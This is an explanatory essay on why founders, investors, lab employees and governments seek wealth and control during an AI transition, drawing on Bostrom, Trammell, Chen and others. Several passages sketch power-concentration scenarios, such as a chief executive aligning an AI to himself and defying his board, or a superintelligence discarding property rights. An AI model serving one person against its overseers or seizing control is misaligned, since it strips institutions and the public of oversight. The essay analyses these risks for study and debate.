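# Why founders, investors and other powerful actors seek wealth and power during an AI transition

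## What is being sought, and why is seeking it a puzzle?

Artificial intelligence is currently a tool, and most work still needs people. The *AI transition* is the period in which AI develops from such a tool into systems that can do most or all human work, and do it better than people. A good transition could make everyone rich, but a bad one could kill everyone, and then nobody's fortune would help. Yet founders, investors, laboratory employees and governments compete for wealth and control while the systems are still being built, and few of them hand any of it over to humanity as a whole.

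*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do most cognitive work as well as people. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two co-authors sketched a route from one to the other. As Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, picture it, cheap and generally intelligent machines take over almost all human labour, scientific research included. Early superintelligent systems then help to build better ones, and economic growth speeds up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. (They treat all this as an assumption to reason from, and don't try to prove that it will happen.)

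*Aligned AI* is AI that reliably does what those who direct it intend. The definition leaves open whose intentions count. An AI that faithfully served one chief executive would be aligned in this sense, and so would one that served a parliament, or everybody. A lot of the disagreement below stems from this open question.

*Position* is the wealth, ownership, office or control over AI that an actor holds during the transition. *Ceding* is giving up position, or making a binding commitment to give it up, in favour of humanity as a whole. A founder who signs a contract today that will pass most of her future profits to the world's population has ceded some of her position, even though she has not lost any money yet. Selling her shares to another investor would not count as ceding.

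### Who holds what

A founder's position usually starts with shares, which carry a claim on profits and a vote, but the two can be separated. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) imagines a company with three classes of share, all with a claim on the profits, that carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If a founder owned just 1% of the shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held the bottom class, she would cast about 91% of the votes. A founder could therefore sell or give away nearly all of her wealth and keep control of the company. In June 2025, by Bostrom's account, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but a few people held the controlling stakes. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private, and nonprofit bodies partly owned or controlled some of the private companies.

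Investors also hold claims on profits, sometimes with voting rights. If AI advanced far enough, those claims would entitle them to part of a *windfall*, meaning profits from AI so large that they make up a substantial share of the world economy. Investors don't have to guess which laboratory will earn the windfall because, as Bostrom points out, they can buy into all the plausible contenders.

Laboratory employees may also own shares, but their more unusual asset is access to the models, which they train, test and guard. Bostrom compares a very fast transition to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations and which depends on the judgment of field commanders. He argues that the faster the transition, the more its outcome depends on the values and competence of whoever happens to hold the key posts at the time.

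Their office gives officials the powers of a state. The government of the country where a laboratory is based can ban a product, halt work on more advanced models, insist on vetting staff, buy stock, hinder competitors, or take over the company. Other governments have fewer options. They can buy shares, close their own markets to a company that breaks their laws, put pressure on the host government and, as a last resort, seize any data centres in their territory.

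Another thing people seek is direct control, which means being the person whose instructions the most capable model follows, or who can switch off the computers it runs on. Legal authority and actual control may not match here. The online essay *on owning galaxies* describes a chief executive who has aligned an AI to himself personally. His board has the legal right to dismiss him, but he might not leave.

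### The argument that none of it matters afterwards

Some people who expect superintelligence within a few years think that the whole competition rests on a mistake. Their argument goes like this:

1. Almost everything about the long-run future depends on which of two engineering problems people solve first: how to build a superintelligence, or how to build an aligned one.
2. If people build an unaligned superintelligence first, it kills everyone. The head of the laboratory that built it dies like everybody else.
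3. If they build an aligned one first, everyone gets utopia. The head of the laboratory doesn't get a shinier utopia than the rest.
4. History has no third place to end up.
5. So position makes no difference to how its holder fares in the end. Its only remaining use is to affect which of the two problems people solve first.

On this view, the people racing to build AI are confused rather than wicked. They are acting against their own interests as much as anyone else's, so others need to explain the mistake to them, not defeat them.

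The blogger Scott Alexander makes a gentler version of the case in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, written for well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear they have only a few years left to get rich before they are stuck in a "permanent underclass". Alexander admits that a few oligarchs could capture everything, but he thinks this covers only a narrow range of outcomes between annihilation and plenty. Even then, he says, his readers would be fine, because Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. At worst, they would each own a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies. Alexander suggests that people who spend these years getting rich might end up with a moon 20% bigger than other people's.

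Bostrom had set out the arithmetic behind the joke the year before. Suppose one person ends up owning 1,000 galaxies and gives 0.1% of that, or one galaxy, to the people now alive. A galaxy like ours has at least a hundred billion stars, and there are about eight billion people, so each could get about ten solar systems without having invested anything. This requires only one slightly generous person among the winners, and Bostrom thinks it plausible that today's significant investors in leading AI companies include at least one. He adds that charities with stakes in those companies could make the same gift, or a government could, by taxing part of the profits and spending a fraction of one percent of its GDP on foreign aid.

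Growth on Earth alone could make resources plentiful. Bostrom and colleagues calculated in 2018 that paying every human being $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require the world economy to grow by a factor of 50 to 75, or about six doublings. At the pace of the past century, when output per person doubled every 35 years or so, that would take around two centuries. On some models of growth after human-level AI, the economy would double in a year or even a month. Bostrom and colleagues conclude that when resources are that plentiful, the amount of generosity hardly matters as long as it isn't zero.

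Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025) reports that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away around $50 billion a year. Assuming a 5% return on their wealth, that is only about 6% of their income, which Moorhouse and MacAskill take as weak evidence that getting richer doesn't make people proportionally more giving. But $50 billion is also about 0.3% of the billionaires' wealth, and Bostrom's handout needs only 0.1%, once, so a year of giving at the present rate would more than cover it. However, donors today choose their causes, and Bostrom's sum works only if somebody chooses to give to every person alive, in roughly equal parts.

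### Why the arithmetic may comfort nobody

Bostrom doesn't think that his own sum settles the matter, and he gives several reasons.

The bonanza may never come. Other civilisations may have claims on the galaxies that look free to us. Or we may be living in a computer simulation, in which case there may be no galaxies out there to hand round at all. (Bostrom takes this possibility more seriously than most people do, but the general point survives without it: the sum depends on big assumptions about physics and about who else is around.)

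Generosity may also change. People who give to charity in 2026 do so in a familiar world, with neighbours, a reputation and a tax code. Bostrom sees no guarantee that philanthropists, charities or states will behave the same way after such a deep transformation.

Some wants, moreover, are for having more than others have, and no quantity of solar systems satisfies those.

His last reason is psychological, and it may explain more behaviour than the rest. Even if the calculation is right, it may not feel real enough beforehand to reassure anyone. A promise of ten solar systems from an unknown benefactor is a strange thing to plan a life around, whereas ordinary shares have a price that their owner can watch rise. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still want the shares, just as people who believe the statistics on flying can still be afraid on a plane.

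### Three kinds of wanting

Bostrom's remark about wants deserves more care, because the word "rich" covers several different desires, and plenty meets only some of them.

A *satiable preference* is a want that a limited amount of resources can fully meet. Health is the standard example. Once you have a body that doesn't fail and medicine that works, more resources won't make you healthier. The desire for power can be satiable too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none.

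A *linear preference* is one for which twice the resources are always twice as good. Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought paper, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, gives the example of someone who values 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000. MacAskill's summary of the paper uses the example of a person who collects galaxies like stamps. A linear preference need not be selfish, since someone who wants there to be as many happy lives as possible would also have a use for every additional galaxy.

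A *positional preference* is a desire to have more than others, which general abundance cannot satisfy. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who owns galaxy-sized art installations and wants more of them than a cosmic rival has.

One way to tell these wants apart is to imagine that everyone's holdings double overnight in a world that is already rich. Someone with satiable wants would hardly care, while someone with linear wants would be twice as well off. Someone who wants to be ahead would be no better off, because his rival's holdings would have doubled too. If only the rival's holdings doubled, the first two people wouldn't care, but the third would be worse off.

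It is hard to say which of these motives drives any particular founder or investor, partly because people with different motives may want the same thing at today's level of wealth. Someone who wants a safe old age, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds and someone who wants to beat a competitor may all want the next billion dollars. Their choices would differ only once there was plenty for everyone. They may not know their own motives either, since nobody has yet had a galaxy's worth of resources and found out whether they still wanted more.

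### Which premise fails, and what follows

The argument that position is worthless depends on four premises. Its defenders state three of them more or less openly: there are only two outcomes, the change is sudden, and an aligned AI serves everybody, whoever launches it. The fourth, which is easy to miss, is that utopia leaves nobody wanting more. Each premise can fail separately, and each failure gives people different motives for seeking position.

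A rough formula helps to keep track. Write the value of position to its holder as

B + p·E + Δp·V

where B is what position brings before superintelligence arrives, p is the chance that things go well, E is the extra that position brings its holder afterwards over what everyone else gets, Δp is the change in p that comes from this person holding the position, and V is the whole value of a good outcome. The argument then says that B is small because the wait is short, and that E is zero. That leaves only the last term.

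Take the sudden change first. People who make the argument do exempt the years before superintelligence, and some of them expect no more than five. If it takes twenty-five, B stops being small. A person has to live through those years, perhaps without a wage, perhaps in a country whose institutions are coming apart. Bostrom and colleagues separate two things that could happen to people in such a period. Wealth and influence could become more concentrated, or they could be shuffled, so that who is rich afterwards has little to do with who was rich before. Either prospect gives someone with perfectly modest wants a reason to build up a cushion, and this is the motive of self-protection. (How good a cushion money makes is a separate question. The essay *by default capital will matter more than ever after agi* holds that money will persist, because even abundance is finite and somebody must allocate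 it.)

The premise about whom the AI serves looks even weaker. By definition, an aligned AI does what its directors intend, and the people who build it choose, or at least heavily influence, its aims. Defenders of the argument grant this and reply that the details of utopia may depend on who launches it, but you'd be very happy with anyone's version. That may be true of the current contenders, but it is an empirical claim about particular people and organisations and doesn't follow from anything about AI.

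Informed people disagree widely on this point, as the discussion under *on owning galaxies* shows. The essay predicts that property rights won't survive, because they rest on force and superintelligence will be a greater force than any state. It argues that even an AI that truly had humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed on the day it took over. One commenter instead expects companies to go on training AI to follow a written specification, which will tell it to serve its users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board. In this commenter's view, a chief executive who tried to slip his own name into the specification would have to get past his alignment staff, his shareholders and the government. Money could then stay valuable, partly because the people who run AI companies and make policy are rich and have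 a stake in the present order, and partly because nobody would have had time to change it. Another commenter accepts that one man would find it hard to cheat the rest of his company, but asks whether the company would find it equally hard to cheat the rest of the world.

If the essay is right, shares may well be worthless after the transition, as the original argument holds, but control over what the AI aims at would be worth more than anything anyone has ever owned. A person who saw this clearly would worry less about money and a great deal about who gives the AI its instructions. That worry can take the form of distrust, where they want to stop a rival from getting there first because the rival's AI might leave them and the people close to them with nothing. It can also take the form of a wish to steer, where they have their own views on what the future should contain. The two feel different,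 and different evidence would dispel them. Proof that the rival is decent would ease the distrust but may not weaken the wish to steer.

Relaxing the claim that there are only two outcomes has a similar effect. Bostrom and colleagues mention automated policing and surveillance, which could let a regime keep itself in power without support from the public or even from wider elites. People would survive under such a regime, but it would not be utopia. E could be enormous in that case, because it would measure the distance between the rulers and everybody else. People might seek position because they fear being ruled or because they would like to rule. Positional wants are another reason to seek it, since command over others is about the only thing that abundance leaves scarce by definition.

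The premise that utopia satisfies everyone is false for a person with linear wants, who values resources in proportion to their quantity. To this person, 1,000 galaxies of a hundred billion stars each are worth ten trillion times as much as ten solar systems. A person with satiable wants values the two almost equally. The same shareholding is therefore an extraordinarily good bet for the first person and a trivial bonus for the second.

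The last term, Δp·V, remains even if every premise holds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a good outcome has a 50% chance and is worth 100 to someone, and that position would add 0.1 to that value. The personal bonus is then worth 0.05, while raising the chance of a good outcome by one percentage point is worth 1, or twenty times as much. So a person who fully accepts the argument meant to show that competing is pointless still has a strong reason to fight for position if he believes his laboratory is more careful than the others. His rivals can believe the same about their own laboratories, and they cannot all be right.

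### Humanity cannot receive anything

One reason people who don't need position for themselves don't simply give it to everybody is that humanity as a whole isn't an agent. It has no bank account and can't sign contracts or issue instructions. They can only cede position to an institution that claims to act for humanity, such as a government, a foundation, an international body or a fund, and each of these has its own officers, rules and weaknesses. Handing an AI project to the United States government, for instance, would put it under a public authority but, by Bostrom's count, leave 95.8% of the world's people without ownership or influence.

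Money is easier to divide than control. Eight billion people could in principle each receive an equal payment, though someone would have to keep the list and send the money. But they can't each direct the same AI system, so someone has to frame the choices and count the votes, which gives that person a position of power. This makes a founder's refusal to give up control hard to interpret. She may want to keep what she has, or she may have considered the available recipients and trusted none of them.

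Countries have tried this once in international law, in almost exactly these words, for the minerals of the deep seabed. Under *Section 2. Principles Governing the Area*, part of the United Nations' 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, all rights in those resources are "vested in mankind as a whole". The same sentence names an Authority to act on mankind's behalf, without which the phrase would have no practical effect. The Authority must also share the financial benefits fairly among nations. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–25 July 2025*, the Authority's Assembly was still recommending that the secretariat develop the concept of a fund as one possible way to distribute the income. A year later, the Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 20 July 2026* reports that delegates were still discussing how to put the common-heritage regime into operation.

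Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals* reports that The Metals Company tried to bypass the Authority by applying for a permit to mine in international waters under the law of the United States, which had never ratified the convention. Delegates at the Authority's 2025 session condemned the move. A laboratory that ceded its position to a similar body for AI would face both difficulties. The body might need decades to pass anything on, and competitors might find a government willing to license them outside its rules.

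## Is it a way to protect oneself while the economy changes?

A public body that takes decades to pay out can't help someone whose job disappears next year. Until people can rely on an institution to support them through the AI transition, they have reason to protect themselves. Savings, an official post or a job at a leading AI lab all seem like ways to do that.

People in this position may fear losing their income if machines come to do their work for less than it costs to house and feed a person. They may also fear for their safety if governments turn harsh or lose control, or fear dying of an ordinary illness a few years before AI-driven medicine could have cured it. Money protects against some of these dangers better than others. It can replace a lost wage, but it may attract the attention of a hostile government, and it can't buy a cure that nobody has found yet.

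### What could happen to wages

Economists use *capital* to mean machines, buildings, software and other things made for use in production, and often the money that buys them. Production has mostly needed both capital and labour. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, uses hammers to explain why this has protected workers. A worker with two hands gets little out of a third hammer. So when the rich accumulate hammers, each extra hammer earns its owner less, while workers become scarcer relative to hammers and earn more. Capital's share of income in developed countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40%.

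Robots that could swing the hammers and build more robots would remove this limit. Each additional robot would be about as useful as the last, and the share of income going to owners of capital would rise towards 100%.

Most people own very little capital. By Trammell's figures, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and 42% held no shares in 2022. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. Trammell suggests that income inequality in a fully automated economy might settle at around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Owning a house would not help much either, since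 an ordinary family home plays no part in making chips or robots.

The essay takes its title from Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without end unless governments redistribute heavily. Trammell thinks Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) separates two claims in this argument, that labour's share of income will go to zero and that, if it does, a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from growing extreme. Albrecht found the argument hard to keep track of because it involves so many questions at once, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really ends up paying a tax.

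A person worried about her wage needs to know only what will happen to labour's share of income, which depends mainly on whether automation is complete. Trammell grants that if AI made the economy vastly more productive but people were still necessary for some important goods and services, demand for labour would soar and its share of income could even rise. The same technology could therefore ruin workers or enrich them, depending on whether the last few tasks can be automated. Nobody knows yet whether they can, and that uncertainty is a reason to want savings.

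### What could happen to everything else

In a gloomier version of the case, people lose more than their pay. This version has three steps and comes from an essay on the blog No Set Gauge, which Scott Alexander summarizes in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*.

One argument for seeking wealth as protection is that AI lets money buy results more directly. At present, a rich person who wants something difficult done has to find talented people, who are rare, hard for an outsider to judge, and often committed to goals of their own. AI software that does a researcher's work has none of these drawbacks, and anyone who can pay for the chips can run another copy. People who start without money therefore lose their usual ways to get ahead, including founding companies.

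Since the industrial revolution, a government that wanted a strong country has needed educated workers with a fair amount of freedom. Those workers could strike, and soldiers could refuse orders. A government whose economy and army both ran on AI would not need either group. It might still treat people well out of law, habit or kindness, but it wouldn't lose power if it stopped.

Finally, if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers and earns the same return, the ranking of people by wealth never changes. People who start the period poor stay at the bottom, and so do their children.

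People most often repeat the last step, but it should be the least worrying one for someone who wants to protect herself. Her wants can be satisfied, so she can live with a frozen ranking as long as people at the bottom are comfortable. In a rich enough world, a little generosity would make them comfortable, but whether anyone provides it depends on the second step. She has much more to fear from a government that no longer needs her than from other people being far richer.

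Trammell is less pessimistic about governments, at least democratic ones. He thinks full automation would make redistribution easier in one respect, because the state would no longer need to let people keep large rewards to motivate them to work hard. He also questions whether ordinary people must lose their political power along with their jobs. Power can come from being needed for production, but it can also come from being able to cause destruction, and AI may spread that ability widely. This is an uncomfortable basis for hope, and Trammell wants people to have only enough of this ability to give them a say in how laws are written. He sees the mobility of capital as the practical obstacle to redistribution, because robot factories that no longer need skilled workers nearby can move to whichever country taxes them least.

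### Would being rich help?

Suppose the fears are justified. It still doesn't follow that wealth built up beforehand would protect its owner, and the historical record is discouraging.

The blogger Beren Millidge points to the landed aristocracy, which owned nearly all the capital in most societies and ran their politics before the Industrial Revolution. Within one or two centuries, aristocrats had little or no influence, even though their fortunes should have helped them make the huge investments that the new factories, canals and railways needed. In many countries, they lost their influence peacefully.

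Part of the reason is that the capital worth owning shifted from land to factories, which the old owners didn't understand and which outsiders could start with a small loan. An aristocrat could in theory have protected himself by buying a share of everything, but most of the growth went to new firms that he couldn't buy into early. Even now, no fund lets an ordinary saver own a piece of every start-up. Owning a piece also doesn't bring much control, because managers know far more about a company than its shareholders do.

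Suppose the economy doubles ten times, and each time half of the new wealth goes to people who already hold capital and half goes to newcomers. A family that owned everything at the start would end up about 58 times richer, but its share of the economy would fall to under 6%.

Millidge is mainly concerned with whether humanity as a whole could stay in charge of an AI economy by owning it, and he thinks it couldn't. But his history suggests that wealth is a fairly good way for someone to stay financially secure, even if it is unlikely to keep them on top. The family has lost its place but can still pay for anything it needs 58 times over. Millidge also expects that almost everybody might live in abundance while the human share of the economy shrinks towards nothing.

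The Roman senators fared worse. In the late western Empire, the law tied many tenant farmers to the land they worked for large landowners, which helped the senators control the people below them. By the 8th century, however, the senators had mostly disappeared as a ruling class, and military leaders and churchmen held power. The senators had come to depend on armed men from outside their own ranks, who eventually had no need of them. If AI systems come to guard property, whoever commands those systems will be able to do without the owners in much the same way.

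Great wealth can also be dangerous. When Sulla seized Rome in 82 BC, he posted lists of his enemies and confiscated their estates, and a rich man on the losing side was worse off than a poor one. A ruler who had just gained power through AI and was unsure of keeping it might see other people's fortunes the same way. And if property rights don't survive superintelligence, as *on owning galaxies* predicts, wealth wouldn't help even people whom nobody persecuted.

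One reply is that a saver can ignore the futures in which savings do nothing. If everyone dies or everyone is rich, she has lost little by saving. She saves for the cases in between, where markets and courts still work but her old wage is gone and state help is late or meagre. This seems right for an ordinary person's budget, where it justifies keeping a few years' expenses in the bank.

Protecting oneself from economic change doesn't justify a fortune. Money also gives little protection to someone whose main fear is disorder or a harsh government. An office, or a place among the people who direct the AI, would protect her better, so fear for their safety leads people to seek control much sooner than fear for their income does.

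### AI shares as insurance

Someone who fears losing her wage to AI can buy shares in the companies that would profit from replacing her. Suppose a programmer has $50,000 to invest and a 20% chance of being replaced by AI within ten years. If she is replaced, AI shares quadruple and she has $200,000 just as her salary stops. If she isn't, the shares lose four fifths of their value and she is left with $10,000, but she still has her job. On average she ends up with $48,000, a loss of $2,000. The purchase can still be sensible, as fire insurance is, because it pays out when she needs the money most.

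In *Hedging the Singularity*, the Federal Reserve economist Andrew Chen (2026) works out what would happen to share prices if many people thought this way. Chen wrote the specification and the preface, and AI agents produced nearly all the rest. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a sudden leap in AI. If a leap happens, the economy grows by half, but the typical household's share halves, so the household has a quarter less to spend. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while those on other shares rise by a fifth.

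The household will pay extra for AI shares as insurance, because they pay out when it is poorer. If the yearly chance of a leap in AI is 1%, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares cost 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1%, the figures are nearly the same, at 10.4 and 9.8. The risk of extinction makes this insurance less attractive, because the household can't collect dividends if everyone dies. If the yearly chance is 1% and one leap in five kills everyone, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times their dividends.

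These results show that fear alone could double the price of AI shares under the chosen assumptions, but not that it has done so. Buyers who expect large profits would also push prices up, so the share price alone isn't enough to tell whether buyers were motivated by fear or greed.

The insurance is also incomplete, because the public can't buy founders' stakes or shares in unlisted companies. Trammell reports that private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. An employee paid partly in her laboratory's shares therefore gets insurance that outsiders can't buy, which may be a reason to stay even if she has doubts about the work.

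People who can't insure themselves may prefer to stop AI. In one of Chen's propositions, a sufficiently cautious household would block AI even if it made society as a whole richer. Chen warns in the preface that the proposition is wrong as written and holds only if one leaves out the risk of extinction. Still, the same fear of economic loss could lead one person to join an AI laboratory and another to campaign against it.

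We can partly tell whether people want insurance from what they buy. A person who wants a secure income should spread her money over many companies and be glad to sell some of her shares in her employer, because if a rival wins she could lose her job and her savings together. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that an index fund is safer than guessing which AI company will win, since IBM didn't end up dominating computing, nor Yahoo the internet. Trammell advises readers who care about their place in the future distribution of wealth, rather than how much they have in absolute terms, to take unusually large risks, though he writes that they will probably go bust. That strategy doesn't suit someone looking for safety. A founder who keeps nearly everything in one company has something much closer to a bet, or a means of control, than to insurance.

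### The "permanent underclass"

In 2025 and 2026, people in Silicon Valley talked about escaping the "permanent underclass", or "getting the bag" while labour still pays. This talk is weak evidence that self-protection motivates people.

For one thing, much of it comes from critics describing what other people say. Astral Codex Ten says that poor people aren't the ones spreading the idea, and that those who worry about it think only the true oligarchs will have a good time later. If that description is fair, many people who use the phrase fear being ordinary rather than going hungry, and a guaranteed income wouldn't remove that fear.

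People also repeat a catchphrase for different reasons. Some are joking, and some may want a respectable excuse for taking a very well-paid job they wanted anyway. A fear can therefore be widely discussed without changing what people do. Finding out whether it has would require knowing what these people turned down, or whether they would leave once they had saved enough.

The idea explains even less about founders and large investors. Someone with a billion dollars is already as protected against losing a salary as money can make them. If they keep accumulating wealth, they must be worried about something that money doesn't fix, or want something other than protection.

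### Living until the cure

Rich people haven't escaped the danger of death. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill most of them, including ageing. Bostrom asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, deliberately leaving future generations out of the calculation.

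His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, and someone who never aged past that point would live about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

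(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. This startling number comes almost entirely from the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years, to make 60, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Of course, people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the next model the danger falls by a fixed percentage each year, but people go on dying in the meantime, at a rate of about 2.5% a year. Bostrom derives a formula for the best delay, which gives these results:

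| Danger if launched now | Danger falls 1% a year | Danger falls 10% a year | Danger falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | no wait | no wait | 8 months |
| 20% | no wait | 8 months | 15 months |
| 50% | no wait | 9 years | 20 months |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 23 months |

In the row for 50%, the longest wait is in the middle because a long wait is worthwhile only when safety research makes slow but real progress. If the research achieves almost nothing, waiting just means more deaths from other causes, and if it achieves a great deal, the work is soon finished.

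If the danger from the launch is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting another year lowers it by two percentage points. But one person in forty dies during that year, and most of them would have survived the launch, so the two effects nearly cancel out. If the danger is 50%, waiting a year lowers it by five points and is plainly worth it.

How long a person should wait depends heavily on age. If the danger falls by a tenth each year, a person with 60 years left should, by the formula, wait until it reaches about 13%, while a person with 10 years left should go ahead at about 48%. Bostrom also expects the sick and the poor to prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose. A founder in his sixties and an employee in her twenties could therefore agree on all the facts and still want different launch dates.

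The more elaborate models allow for people who care less about the distant future, or who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Both usually lengthen the optimal wait somewhat. Bostrom also supposes that safety research will go fastest just after the first AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system. On that assumption, the best plan is often to build AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

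### What is wrong with the calculation

The simplest model treats life expectancy as the only thing that counts, and hardly anyone lives that way. Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them on the spot. He also mentions in a footnote that one can read the danger as the fraction of people who die, rather than as the chance that everyone does. Read like that, the 97% limit describes a bargain in which 97 people in every hundred die so that the other three can live for 1,400 years. The average goes up, and most people would call it monstrous. (The figure marks where life expectancy breaks even. It isn't a level of danger that Bostrom says anyone should accept.)

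Leaving out future generations matters even more, because extinction would end everything that people might do or become, whereas a delay would lead to the deaths of some people now living. In his online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says that finding the best date overall would require weighing other important factors. Many people also care about their children or want the world to continue, and a count of one's own years of life leaves out both concerns.

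Some critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worry more about how people will use the paper than about its mathematics. A commenter on LessWrong expects people to quote its surgery comparison in favour of faster AI development and forget the qualifications. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. At 58, he has more to gain than most people from getting new medicine early, but he worries about AI killing him before he turns 65.

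A laboratory that launched a superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom, unlike a surgery patient, hadn't consented. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who was holding back because of the danger might go ahead once it had fallen to a level acceptable to him but not to everyone else.

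The wish to live longer doesn't fully explain why people seek wealth or power. A cure works no matter who discovers it, so a person who only wants to survive needs somebody to succeed soon, but it needn't be him. He has a reason to seek wealth or power only if he thinks he can speed up progress or make it safer, or if he expects the owners of the cure to ration it.

### How much protection would be enough?

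A person who fears for her income wants a limited amount, and somebody else could guarantee it. In one of Chen's examples, a leap in AI makes the economy ten times larger but halves the typical household's spending. A 30% tax on the AI owners would leave the household with 3.5 times what it had before, even if more than a quarter of the proceeds were wasted. Someone who trusted a promise of such support would no longer need AI shares to protect her income.

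Someone who fears the government itself is harder to reassure, because the institution guaranteeing her safety is also the one that might harm her. She would want courts, elections or rival centres of power that could make the government keep its promises, and perhaps the right to move elsewhere. These wants are limited too, though no one can satisfy them by giving her money.

The wish to live long enough for the cure is different, because people could die waiting even if their income and rights were guaranteed. Medicine could lower that risk. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without AGI. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry a smaller risk of death than waiting ten years does now, so people who had been in a hurry to save their own lives could be patient.

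## Is it distrust of what others would do?

Even a very patient person gains little by waiting if somebody less patient launches anyway. Many people who build AI say this is why they go ahead. They say they would like the world to move more slowly, but they don't trust others to slow down, or to build AI properly if those others finish first.

This distrust can take three forms, and each calls for a different remedy.

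*Distrust of restraint* is the belief that others will carry on even if you stop. You can believe this without thinking badly of them, since they may be carrying on only because they believe the same about you. Proof that they had stopped would remove the distrust.

*Distrust of care* is the belief that others will build AI sloppily and lose control of it. Proof that they had slowed down would help only if they used the extra time well. Seeing their safety tests or giving them better methods would help more.

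*Distrust of ends* is the belief that others will use AI for something terrible. Better safety methods may make this fear worse, because an aligned AI would reliably carry out a tyrant's orders. Limits on the winner's power might help, such as shared control or a court that the winner has to obey.

People often hold several of these beliefs at once. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warns of a commercial race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners because their rivals do. He also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that declining to build AI may leave it to authoritarian powers. Proof that his competitors had slowed down would address his worry about the commercial race, but not his worry about authoritarian powers.

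### Two laboratories and one decision

Suppose laboratories A and B must each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows how much each laboratory values each outcome, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A's managers expect B to slow, they do best to slow too, because slowing gives them 4 rather than 3. If they expect B to race, racing gives them 2 rather than 1. Game theorists call this an *assurance game*, in which each player would slow if sure that the other would. Two laboratories that both want to slow down can still race if neither is sure enough that the other will slow.

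If p is the chance that B slows, slowing is worth 4p + (1 − p) to A and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is better when p is above one half. But if A's managers think that B would use its victory to rule over them, so that being left behind is worth −4 to them instead of 1, they would have to be about 86% sure that B would slow.

Distrust of ends can also turn this game into a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose each side fears the other's plans so much that it would give up a lot to settle the matter for good, and racing while the other slows is worth 5. Racing is then better whether the other side slows (5 against 4) or races (2 against 1). Both sides would still rather slow together than race together, but proof of B's restraint no longer persuades A's managers to slow down, because they would know from it that they can win. An agreement would hold only if somebody could punish cheating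 by more than the one point it gains.

Greed would produce the same numbers. A founder who wants the whole prize would also value racing alone at 5, and he has a strong incentive to say he is motivated by distrust.

In June 2026, Anthropic described its position much as a player in the assurance game would. Fortune (2026) reports that the company favoured a pause, but only if several well-resourced laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same conditions. The laboratories would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The magazine quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who didn't think the call was genuine and believed Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions about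 the proposed pause.

Amodei's later writing makes it less clear which game he thinks he is in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. (He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.) Only the first reason is about what others would do. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone relevant, and presumes Amodei would still be against it. If so, distrust may explain why Amodei won't slow down much alone, but not why he won't stop.

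### A model of the race

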